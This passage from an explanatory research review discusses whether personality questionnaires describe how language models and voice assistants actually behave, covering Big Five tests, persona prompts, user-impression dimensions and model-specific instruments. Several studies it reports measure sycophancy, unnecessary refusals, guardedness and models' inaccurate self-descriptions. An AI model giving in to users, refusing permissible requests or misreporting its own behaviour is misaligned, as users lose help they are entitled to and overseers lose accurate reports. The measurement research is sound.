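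Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas made some questionnaire answers much more repeatable. For example, the correlation between openness scores from two conversations rose from .01 to .61. But nine models had shown no clear link between their answers to the specific questions and their behaviour, and the personas did not create one in any of them. This is a weak test, since being a discus thrower says little about how someone would judge a moral dilemma.

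### Runs are not individuals

The contrast between .40 and .06 also depends on what varied. A trait is a difference between individuals, but these correlations compare runs of the same model under slightly different settings. When the researchers repeated the settings in another conversation, the Big Five scores correlated at only .01 to .10 with the earlier ones. The run-to-run variation in a model's openness score was almost entirely noise, so it could not predict anything. The specific questions had an advantage because they asked about different strategies in different runs. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and say they intended it, to test whether naming the behaviour helps.

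Their main result therefore shows that small changes in a model's Big Five score don't predict changes in its behaviour. It doesn't establish whether models with high average scores behave differently from models with low ones. In their appendix, models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as more neurotic people do, with a standardised slope of .63. But models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what research on people would suggest. The other six combinations of trait and task had no significant link. With only 11 models, we can conclude little from any of these results.

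### Personality in everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire profiles with their replies to everyday requests. The study used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, advice columns and Reddit. Each question had five possible replies, and 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if people high in agreeableness tended to identify with it.

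Song, Choi and colleagues did not have the models write new replies. They calculated how probable each model found the existing ones:

trait score = average, over all relevant questions, of the log-probability of the replies linked to that trait.

This gave every model a second Big Five profile, based on the replies it was likely to produce. The researchers tested eight open models and compared how the two methods ranked the five traits within each model. The rankings from the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a ten-item version correlated at .77 on average, but the rankings from replies correlated with those two at only .26 and .11. A ranking of five traits is a very rough measure, and the results for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90. The average gap was still statistically significant.

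The models' consistency within each trait also disappeared in the replies. On the questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with the 9% expected by chance. In the replies, it explained no more than expected by chance. A model that rated itself as forgiving and considerate did not consistently favour the agreeable replies.

One reason may be that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. Song, Choi and colleagues rewrote the items to hide this, for instance by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, so some of the original consistency came from recognisable trait words.

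The probability of a reply depends on its length, wording and topic as well as on any trait it expresses. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length, but other features of the text could still hide the effect of a weak trait. The replies were also fixed, so the test cannot show what a model would have written freely.

Researchers have found similar problems with tests of other characteristics. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, and recommends against interpreting such scores without evidence that they match a model's behaviour in realistic use.

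### When an instructed trait changes behaviour

In other studies, telling a model to have a trait did change what it did. Serapio-García and colleagues found this in social media posts, and Hartley and colleagues found it in financial choices. For *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), Hartley's team gave GPT-4o gambles and asked for the smallest sure amount it would accept instead. A 90% chance of $100 pays $90 on average, so someone who would accept less than $90 is risk-averse, and someone who would demand more is risk-seeking.

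They summarised the answers with a model from behavioural economics in which a gain of *x* dollars has a subjective value of x^α. If we ignore the parts of the model that deal with losses and distorted probabilities, a respondent would exchange this gamble for

100 × 0.9^(1/α) dollars.

An α of 1 gives $90 and an α of 0.5 $81, so a lower α means more caution about gains. Without a persona, GPT-4o was close to neutral.

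Hartley and colleagues then set GPT-4o's traits one at a time, using the graded adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues. The level of openness in the prompt correlated at .63 with α, which means GPT-4o became more willing to gamble for gains as openness rose, as open people tend to be. Extraversion had a weaker effect (.28), and the other three traits had no significant effect on α. Several traits, most of all agreeableness, affected how much the model disliked losses.

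Even the highest settings did not make GPT-4o actively seek risk for gains. In the older GPT-4 Turbo, openness had the opposite effect overall. Risk-taking tended to rise with openness within each half of the scale, but not from the low half to the high half, where the adjectives change to their opposites. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was responding to particular words rather than a general idea of openness.

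The choice of adjectives may also explain part of GPT-4o's result. Goldberg's adjectives for openness include "intelligent" and "unintelligent", and a character described as unintelligent might be worse at working out what a gamble is worth.

Big Five descriptions are also an imprecise way to control risk-taking. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares them with direct descriptions of risk tolerance and with statements based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. Measured risk-taking rose with the requested level under all three methods, but the Big Five descriptions covered a narrower range (0.07 to 0.92, compared with 0.00 to 1.35) and unintentionally changed how the agents learned from experience.

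### Why an instruction can work when a score does not

An instructed trait is text in the prompt. The model processes that text both when it answers the questionnaire and when it does the task, so the text can influence both. The researcher can also vary the trait as much as they like, whereas an uninstructed score comes from the default assistant, which hardly changes from one run to the next.

A small invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that

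- questionnaire score = trait + noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the noise
- behaviour = 0.5 × trait + noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise.

The correlation between a model's trait score and its behaviour depends on how much the trait varies. If a researcher instructs the model to adopt personas ranging from very low to very high on the trait, giving it a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation is .54. It falls to .03 if the default assistant gives every answer and the standard deviation is only 0.1, even though the trait affects behaviour just as strongly.

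Comparing different models adds another problem. Meyer and colleagues found that models' scores differ mostly because the models use the answer scale differently, and there is no reason a preference for high numbers would make a model turn over more cards.

Post-training may also use different examples to teach models how to describe themselves and how to behave. Song, Choi and colleagues compared four base models with their post-trained versions, using a questionnaire about values such as benevolence and power. Post-training changed both the values the models reported on the questionnaire and those expressed in their replies, but it generally raised different values in each.

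Persona instructions don't always change a model's behavior, as Han and colleagues found with sycophancy and risk-taking. Their study differed from Hartley and colleagues' in at least two ways that could have affected the results. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default assistant, which already tends to describe itself as agreeable, while Hartley and colleagues varied each trait from low to high. Han and colleagues also required a bare "yes", "no" or number, while Hartley and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step, which gave the persona more opportunity to affect the choice.

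### Weak prediction in people

A possible defence of the Big Five is that its scores predict single acts weakly in people too. That makes it unrealistic to expect a model's agreeableness score to predict whether it will give in to a user, or to expect a perfect result in Han and colleagues' test.

If the true value of all 88 correlations had been .20, about 15 should have been significant in the expected direction, given the number of runs, but only one was. It is more likely that the scores varied only by noise, in which case the test provides little evidence for or against the Big Five.

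Song, Choi and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the defence, because the researchers checked their method on people. They used four-fifths of the participants to work out which replies went with which traits and values, then found that the rest identified more with the replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. The human check is easier in one respect, since saying that a reply resembles your own thinking is still a self-report. But it shows that the replies contain information about personality that a questionnaire can predict in people.

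People's traits predict the average of many different acts better than they predict any single act. The card game and the dilemmas don't test this, because each repeats one kind of choice. Song, Choi and colleagues came closer to testing it by averaging over many everyday situations, and the profiles still did not match. A convincing test would need far more than 11 models, each observed in many different situations.

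The wording of the questions is unlikely to be the whole problem, since researchers have found a similar gap with questions written for models. Questionnaires are also less necessary for models than for people. Psychologists use them partly because watching someone at work for a year is expensive, but Kocielnik and colleagues ran their main experiment, with about 103,000 calls to the models, for roughly $200. At that price, a company can usually just test whether a model gives in to users.

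## Which dimensions do people use to describe machines?

A company may also want to know how a model comes across to its users. The psycholexical approach is well suited to studying these impressions. In 2020, Völkel and colleagues repeated it with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant to see whether the Big Five would appear.

### Why people see personality in devices

When the company Shark surveyed 8,000 users of robot vacuum cleaners, more than half said they had named theirs, and 63% of those said it had a personality. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey, noting that it was not representative, and summarises two explanations by the psychologist Nicholas Epley for why people do this. One is that people want company and will find it in objects if no other people are around. The other is that they want to understand and control their surroundings.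 For example, deciding that a vacuum cleaner is "stubborn" gives its owner at least a rough idea of what it will do at the next doorstep.

Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued in 1994 that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to each other, and language is one of the strongest triggers, even in small amounts. In *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages* (Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer, 2024), 168 people judged short replies from supposed chatbots. Some replies contained social phrases such as "Great!" or "That's sad", some began with a question that summed up what the user had said, and others had both or neither. The social phrases changed ratings of warmth and most of the Big Five traits, while the summarising questions alone affected only neuroticism. Neither changed how competent or trustworthy the chatbots seemed.

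Heppner and colleagues conclude that people project a personality onto such systems and that the technology itself has none. Their experiment cannot settle whether this is true of language models, but it shows that a few words in a fixed text are enough to create an impression of personality.

### How designers came to use the Big Five

Designers have practical reasons to give an assistant a consistent character. An insurance company might want its telephone agent to sound reliable, while a carmaker might want an enthusiastic and funny assistant for a sports car. The Big Five offered designers a ready-made set of scales and decades of research on how each trait shows in speech and gesture.

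In *A Framework of Personality Cues for Conversational Agents* (2022), Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that had used personality research to design chatbots, voice assistants and animated characters. They found 148 cues, such as speaking louder and faster to seem extraverted. More than 90 of the cues concerned extraversion or introversion, and only six concerned openness. Some cues were very specific, such as slow, emotional speech, which made an agent seem more conscientious only in a female voice.

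The verbal habits that signal a personality trait in people do not always signal it in chatbots. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (2022), Völkel, Mayer and colleagues had 34 people use three chatbots for four days each. The participants recognised the extraverted and average chatbots as intended, but the chatbot given the verbal habits of introverted people did not seem introverted to them. Perhaps people see reserve as normal for a chatbot, not as a sign of introversion.

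Many of these design studies also measured the result with a questionnaire written to describe people. Such a questionnaire can show whether one agent seems more extraverted than another, but not whether users would notice extraversion unprompted.

### Collecting words for voice assistants

Völkel and colleagues therefore began with users' own words, which they collected in three ways:

- **Survey.** They asked 135 people for five adjectives that described the personality of a voice assistant. This produced 228 different words.
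- **Laboratory.** Thirty people used Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant for seven tasks each, such as sending a message or asking for a joke, and described each assistant afterwards. This produced 176 words.
- **Reviews.** Software extracted the adjectives and adverbs from 30,000 online reviews of Google Assistant, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. The researchers kept the 383 words that could describe the assistant itself.

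"Helpful" was the most common description in both the survey and the laboratory. But only 28 words appeared in all three collections, while 493 appeared in just one, so a fourth method would probably have added many new words.

The researchers then added Goldberg's 339 adjectives for human personality. Without those words, the Big Five would have had little chance to appear. The combined list had 870 words. Removing slang, ambiguous words and similar problem cases left 592, and merging synonyms left 349. They also dropped the negative word from pairs such as "honest" and "dishonest", because people easily misread negations.

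Finally, 744 adults in the United States rated how typical each word was of the assistant they used most, on a four-point scale from "untypical" to "typical". About 26% rated Siri, 33% Alexa and 41% Google Assistant. They took 17 minutes on average, or roughly three seconds per word.

### The ten factors

Factor analysis produced ten factors, which together explained 49% of the variance in the ratings. Völkel and colleagues consider the unexplained half comparable to what human Big Five research leaves over. The names are their own:

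| Factor | Sample words | Closest human dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, combative | low agreeableness |
| Dysfunctional | lazy, moody, forgetful, inoperable | neuroticism and low conscientiousness, in part |
| Serviceable | informative, accurate, thorough, user-friendly | conscientiousness, in part |
| Unstable | nervous, grumpy, temperamental | neuroticism |
| Approachable | peaceful, gentle, respectful | agreeableness |
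| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, chatty | extraversion |
| Social-Inclined | willing, kind, patient | agreeableness |
| Social-Assisting | diplomatic, vigilant, meticulous | agreeableness and conscientiousness |
| Self-Conscious | assertive, creative, introspective | openness and extraversion, in part |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, fake, monitoring | none |

Völkel and colleagues link three of the factors to agreeableness, Unstable to neuroticism, and Serviceable partly to conscientiousness. The other matches in the last column are based on the sample words and are debatable.

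Agreeableness therefore splits into several factors, which makes sense for products designed to assist. "Self-Conscious" here describes an assistant that seems to have thoughts and ambitions of its own, rather than a shy one.

Serviceable and Artificial are the clearest additions to the dimensions used for people. "Thorough" can describe a person or an assistant, but "user-friendly" is not normally used to describe a person. Artificial covers words for being a machine, such as "electronic", and complaints about how machines behave around people, such as "intrusive" and "abrupt". Words like "electronic" would be useless in a study of human personality because they don't distinguish one person from another.

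"Lazy" fell on different dimensions in people, chimpanzees and bonobos. For voice assistants it fell on yet another, Dysfunctional, where it had one of the highest loadings, alongside "dead" and "inoperable".

### What three products can show

The study is seriously limited because its 744 participants rated only three products, Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. If everyone who rated the same product had described it identically, the data would contain only three profiles, which can differ along two dimensions at most, just as three points always lie on a flat surface. At least eight of the ten factors must therefore depend on differences between people who rated the same product.

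Some of those differences may be real, because Alexa works less well for someone whose accent it often mishears and is funnier for someone who asks it for jokes. Others may come from the raters' mood, expectations or habits of answering. In the ape studies, several people rated each animal, so researchers could separate what the raters agreed on from the differences between raters. Völkel and colleagues pooled the ratings of all three assistants and did not separate the two.

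The correlations between the factors suggest that answering habits affected the results. Confrontational correlated at +.27 with Social-Assisting, so people who called their assistant "abusive" were somewhat *more* likely to call it "genial" and "diplomatic". A tendency to tick "typical" for any word would produce this pattern, as it did when Meyer and colleagues compared language models. Dropping so many negative opposites made the habit harder to detect. Social-Assisting also contains many uncommon words, such as "fastidious" and "scrupulous", and raters who were unsure what these words meant may have treated them alike.

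Several of the factors also mix malfunctions with undesirable personality traits. Dysfunctional combines "moody" with "inoperable", and Unstable combines "nervous" with not being easy to use. These problems have different causes, though they may feel the same to an annoyed user. A developer could not tell from a high Dysfunctional score whether to rewrite the assistant's dialogue or repair its microphone.

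Most of the factors describe clearly good or bad traits. Confrontational and Unstable correlated at .64, which suggests that both ratings partly reflect simple dislike. Völkel and colleagues also noticed this and recommend studying evaluation separately from personality.

These dimensions describe people's impressions of an assistant, and they are more useful for design than for prediction. Writers can use the words to agree on how an assistant should sound, and can use the list as a reminder that an assistant also shows a personality when it reports a failure. The study did not test whether the scores predict what an assistant does, and it presents the ten factors only as a first step towards a model.

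### Dimensions for chatbots

Voice assistants in 2020 mostly carried out short commands, while language models can hold long conversations. Kovačević, Holz and colleagues (2024) found eight personality dimensions that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, expressed in conversations with people: decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. Serviceability had also been found for voice assistants. In later work on prompting, they used five dimensions: vibrancy, conscientiousness, civility, artificiality and neuroticism.

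Dregger and colleagues take this reduction as a sign that the new dimensions overlap with human ones. They make the same complaint about the voice-assistant factors, since Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting all resemble agreeableness. A factor analysis of ratings of machines can produce a familiar trait, and giving it a new name makes it harder to use earlier research on that trait. This criticism is fair for those three factors but does not apply to the Artificial factor.

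In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned the eight GPT-3 dimensions into sliders that ran from 1 to 5. Sixty people set the sliders before and during conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. They discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about being chased by a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project. Participants shared a preference for engagement, serviceability and decency across all three tasks, while their other preferences depended on the task.

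This supports using impression dimensions in design, since people could use the sliders to say what they wanted. But the researchers had defined every slider position for the model in writing, so the result does not show that people would have arrived at the same eight dimensions by describing GPT-4.1 in their own words.

### Testing human and machine dimensions together

Dregger and colleagues started with seven dimensions. Three came from the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness), two from other research on people (humour and honesty) and two from the voice-assistant study (artificiality and service orientation). They wrote a questionnaire of about 90 items describing what "the system" does and tested it on 395 people in three experiments.

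The first experiment varied a chatbot's humour. In the second, people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return with good, middling or poor service. The third varied how artificial GPT-4o-mini seemed while it helped people decide whether emails were fraudulent. The sample greeting for the most artificial version was, in translation, "Human detected. Calculating answer... Answer: Hello."

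The second experiment had too few participants for a stable factor analysis. Five dimensions appeared in both the first and third experiments: agreeableness, humour, artificiality, service orientation and Machiavellianism. The researchers had not planned the Machiavellianism dimension, which covers manipulation, control and intrusiveness. Conscientiousness appeared only in the first experiment and honesty only in the third. Both analyses had fewer than two participants per item, so some instability is unsurprising.

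This table compares the three sets of dimensions, matched roughly by name and content:

| Theme | Voice assistants, 2020 | GPT-3, 2024 | Chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Serviceable | Serviceability | Service orientation |
| Kindness | Approachable, Social-Inclined, Social-Assisting | Decency | Agreeableness |
| Liveliness and humour | Social-Entertaining | Vibrancy, Engagement | Humour |
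| Hostility or manipulation | Confrontational | – | Machiavellianism |
| Instability | Unstable, Dysfunctional | Instability, Neuroticism | – |
| Depth or independence | Self-Conscious | Profoundness | – |
| Submission | – | Subservience | – |
| Being a machine | Artificial | – | Artificiality |

The gaps in the last column are weak evidence that people don't use those dimensions to describe machines. Dregger and colleagues left neuroticism and openness out of their model because experts had considered them less relevant, so their study was unlikely to find them. Usefulness and kindness appear in all three studies.

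Extraversion did not form a factor, even though it had its own items. Those about positive energy grouped with agreeableness instead. Dregger and colleagues suggest that sociability and assertiveness suit a chatbot poorly, because it rarely starts a conversation and users do not want it to have its own agenda. The chatbots may also have differed too little in extraversion for a factor to appear, since none of the experiments varied it. The 2022 study with repeated use suggests that people can recognise a chatbot designed to be extraverted.

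In the third experiment, participants also rated the chatbot on a 30-item version of the BFI-2. The alphas ranged from .25 for extraversion to .53 for openness, and the items did not form interpretable factors. On average, 31 of the 135 participants rejected each BFI-2 item as unsuitable, compared with 20 for each item of the new questionnaire.

The new questionnaire's dimensions reached alphas of .74 to .93, but the comparison with the short BFI-2 is biased in its favour. The researchers calculated these alphas from the same data they had used to select items that grouped together. Nearly all the new items are also forward-keyed, whereas half of the BFI-2 items are reverse-keyed, so response bias would favour the new questionnaire. The human items did not form sensible factors, which is better evidence than the alphas that the Big Five did not fit.

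### How far raters agree

If a chatbot has a recognisable manner, different people should describe it similarly. Dregger and colleagues' experiments give a rough indication of this agreement, though they did not measure it directly. This table shows how much of the variation in ratings depended on which version of the chatbot a participant encountered. The share would be 100% if everyone who encountered the same version gave it the same rating and ratings differed between versions.

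| What the researchers varied | What people rated | Share due to the version |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | Aggressive humour | 61% |
| | Sense of humour | 26% |
| Quality of service | Informativeness | 63% |
| Artificiality | Machine-likeness | 23% |
| | Monotony | 5% |
| | Machiavellianism | under 1% |

People largely agreed about obvious features, such as whether a chatbot made jokes at their expense. The high agreement on informativeness comes mostly from one deliberately poor version, which averaged 1.9 out of 5 while the others averaged 3.7 to 4.2. People agreed much less about subtler qualities, though some of that disagreement may arise because those who talked to a live chatbot had different conversations.

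The instructions for the most artificial version included the words "monitoring", "intrusive" and "invasive", which closely match some of the questionnaire's Machiavellianism items, yet they made no detectable difference to the Machiavellianism ratings. Participants' general tendency to see human qualities in objects accounted for about 15% of the variation in those ratings, so the score may reflect the user more than the chatbot. In the humour experiment, however, the same tendency was linked only weakly, and only to conscientiousness and humour ratings, so the finding needs repeating.

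The ratings did reflect differences that mattered to users, but mainly when the researchers made a chatbot worse. Aggressive humour lowered satisfaction to 2.8 out of 5, from 3.7 for GPT-4o without special instructions. Friendly humour did not raise it above 3.7. Poor service lowered people's willingness to recommend the chatbot from 8.2 out of 10 to 2.1. Good service did not clearly improve on GPT-4o's ordinary manner, probably because the model was already very obliging.

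These raters also had far less information than the keepers in the ape studies. Participants in the service experiment watched a roughly two-minute video, and those in the third experiment discussed three emails.

Asking a language model about itself does not replace asking its users. Dregger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Contreras, who built a questionnaire from language models' answers and found five internally consistent factors. The models' scores generally did not predict how human observers judged the corresponding behaviour.

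## Which dimensions appear when the questions are written for language models?

Researchers can write a personality questionnaire around what language models do, with items about refusing requests or adding disclaimers instead of going to parties. If the Big Five fail in language models only because the items and dimensions were made for people, such a questionnaire should work better.

### The case for separate tests

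*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number doesn't mean what it would for a patient.

Psychologists select a test's items based on how a sample of its target population, such as English-speaking adults, answers them. Sühr and colleagues argue that the same test may measure something else in a different population. For example, if sixth-graders took an undergraduate maths exam, differences in their scores might mostly reflect how good they were at secretly using a phone.

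They also consider a human-like score weak evidence of a human-like personality, since a model can get one by giving the same answer every time. The psychologist Paul Meehl wanted experiments to put a theory in "grave danger" of being refuted, and a test that a model can pass this way does not.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for the dimensions on which models actually differ. Anxiety or trust may be meaningless for a model, and other traits may make sense only for models. But a test has to be calibrated on a population, and it is unclear what that population would be for models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built from the same few originals. They acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

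Zierahn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by checking published research against the six marks of a trait. They judge that language models fully meet none of them, though fully meeting them is a demanding standard even for people. They describe the evidence on stability over time and relevance to behaviour as inconclusive or mixed. They suggest looking for characteristics that could meet all six, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, its style, and how well it adapts.

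Zierahn and colleagues accept that human words are still useful for describing how a model comes across, because users often treat models as social partners and personality tests offer a standard vocabulary for doing so. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model relates human traits to one another much as people do, and proposes using this structure to place texts on scales that people have validated. Researchers could then measure the personality a model expresses without asking the model about itself.

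A user can reasonably call a model's reply warm without any theory of what produced it. Claiming that the model will also be considerate when it manages someone's files goes further.

### Three hundred items about model behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents the most thorough questionnaire of this kind. Contreras started with 12 themes from research on AI safety and evaluation, including agreeing with users, refusing, hedging, apologising and volunteering extra help. Each theme got 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four replies to choose from, for a total of 240 statements and 60 scenarios.

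The statements describe habits that an observer could check, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". They don't mention feelings or imply that a habit is a fault. Few models would agree that they refuse requests unnecessarily, so one statement reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times in March 2026, each time in a new conversation. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, using the first 15 runs and giving every model equal weight. Five factors emerged, and 100 statements loaded clearly on one of them:

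| Factor | What a high scorer says about itself | Statements | Alpha | Range of models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, structures its replies, shows enthusiasm | 29 | .97 | 1.49–3.79 |
| Deference | keeps to the request and withholds its own judgement | 26 | .97 | 1.01–1.98 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests and is cautious | 16 | .94 | 2.77–4.67 |
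| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | .93 | 2.12–4.44 |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers to continue | 19 | .94 | 1.81–4.35 |

Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 themes, and Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. It resembles the single dimension into which four of the Big Five merged in the 244-model study. Every model rejected the deferential description of itself, so on this point the models differ only in how firmly they rejected it.

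The models also completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory. None of the 25 correlations between the two sets of scores was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Contreras concludes that the new factors are distinct from the Big Five. A sample of 25 models is too small to support that conclusion. The largest correlation, between Boldness and extraversion, was .53, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .17 to .77. The correlation could also be partly an artefact. Contreras scored extraversion from forward-keyed items only, and the Boldness scale has few reverse-keyed items, so a tendency to agree would raise both scores.

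### Comparing the answers with behaviour

Contreras then tested whether the models' behavior matched their self-descriptions. Each model replied five times to each of 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, for a total of 2,500 replies. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, allowed a model to be opinionated but did not require it.

Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on all five factors, but none rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the replies, which gave a median of 37 ratings per model. This table shows the correlations across the 25 models:

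| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave, so there were real differences between the models, but the models' self-ratings mostly didn't reflect them. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

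Simple counts gave similar results. Self-reported Verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. People's ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .44 and the AI judges' ratings at .87, so the judges were mostly responding to length.

On Responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much better with the AI judges' ratings than with people's. Contreras suggests that models may have learned a shared standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like and apply it to both themselves and others. If so, checking self-reports only against AI judges would make them look more accurate than they are. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = .04) and was one of five possible comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

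### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero. If people's ratings of the models were very noisy, even a perfectly accurate self-report would correlate weakly with them. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without the noise by dividing:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

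To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves, correlated the halves across models, and adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half. For Verbosity, the result was .31. The questionnaire's reliability was .994, based on the agreement between two sets of runs. The highest correlation one could expect to observe was therefore

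√(.31 × .994) = .56,

and the corrected correlation is .40 ÷ .56 = .71.

The corrected correlation is high, but it is no more certain than the original estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the .40 ran from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives a range from about −.3 to above 1, the maximum for a correlation, so the data are compatible with anything from no self-knowledge about verbosity to excellent self-knowledge.

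For the other factors, the correction shows that noisy ratings do not explain the poor results. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings (.62), and its corrected correlation was still only −.18. The other three corrected correlations were −.18 for Deference, .14 for Boldness and .26 for Responsiveness.

### Better words, the same gap

Contreras largely removed human vocabulary as an explanation that defenders of self-report could give for the gap between models' answers and behaviour, but still found the gap. The average correlation between answers and behaviour was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18), which is consistent with a weak link but not a moderate one.

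The models' self-reports were also inconsistent across question formats. Contreras found that rated statements and scenarios on the same themes ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. A model's choice among a scenario's four sample replies therefore did not predict how it would rate a statement on the same theme. Training probably shapes how models answer rating scales separately from how they behave in ordinary conversation.

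*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the Big Five but keeps self-report. Prama and colleagues had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "emotional" and "logical", and placed the results on six dimensions derived from people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models were close to characters like Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Prama and colleagues note that models that rate themselves as precise also make things up, and they treat the self-ratings as products of training rather than neutral measurements. Because the six dimensions come from how people see fictional characters, they are no more specific to language models than the Big Five.

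### Twenty-five models and one author

The five factors are less certain than their high alphas make them seem. Contreras wrote the items alone, with informal comments from language models, and a factor can only appear if there are items for it. The usual statistical check suggested 19 factors, many of them small. Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors for fit, repeatability and ease of interpretation.

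When Contreras repeated the analysis on the other 15 runs, the factors matched with a Tucker's congruence of at least .957. But both sets of runs came from the same 25 models, so the match mainly shows that models answer consistently. Leaving out one developer at a time is a better test. Most factors still matched, but without OpenAI's four models, Verbosity's congruence dropped to .61, far below the usual threshold for even fair similarity.

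The new structure also fitted poorly in a confirmatory factor analysis, with a comparative fit index of .53, or .65 when items could load on several factors. GPT-4's answers to the BFI-2 had reached .58, so by this measure the new structure is hardly an improvement. Long questionnaires tend to get low values on this index. Keeping only the 30 best items raised it to .81, still below the usual target of .95.

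The behavioural test also has limits. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The 20 requests came from an earlier version of the project, and most were not aimed at any given factor. On the four requests meant to bring out caution, self-reported Guardedness correlated at .35 with people's ratings, but there were too few ratings to support a strong conclusion. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for Guardedness overall, which disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.

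### Dimensions from agents' work

If models describe themselves inaccurately, researchers can look for dimensions in what models do instead of using a questionnaire. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published records of models working as agents on tasks such as programming, research and customer service. After filtering and sampling, they analysed 27,803 records from 80 models.

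They described each record in two ways. A language model labelled every step with the kinds of action it contained, such as planning or evaluating, which produced 211 measures of how often and in what order these occurred. A word-counting program supplied another 107 measures of the agent's language. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted for the task and for the software that connected the model to its tools, and kept only measures that passed three tests:

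- **Stability.** Two random halves of a model's records on one kind of task had to give similar results (a reliability of at least .70).
- **Consistency.** Differences between models had to carry over from one kind of task to another (an average correlation of at least .30).
- **Discrimination.** At least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models.

These tests correspond closely to several of the marks of a trait, and 79 of the 318 measures passed. Factor analysis reduced them to six factors, the first two from actions and the other four from language:

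| Factor | What high scorers do | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | state what they will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | analyse what they have just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | write full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
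| Responsible | write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.7 models |
| Energetic | narrate their own checking, with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |
| Absolutist | use many words like "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | most models are near the average |

This is the best evidence so far that models have lasting differences in manner, but it is easy to read too much into the dimensions' names. "Responsible" measures polite, inclusive wording, so an agent that deletes the wrong files could still score high on it. "Talkative" concerns the form of sentences, not how much a model writes. The ape researchers had the same problem with the name "Conscientiousness" in bonobos.

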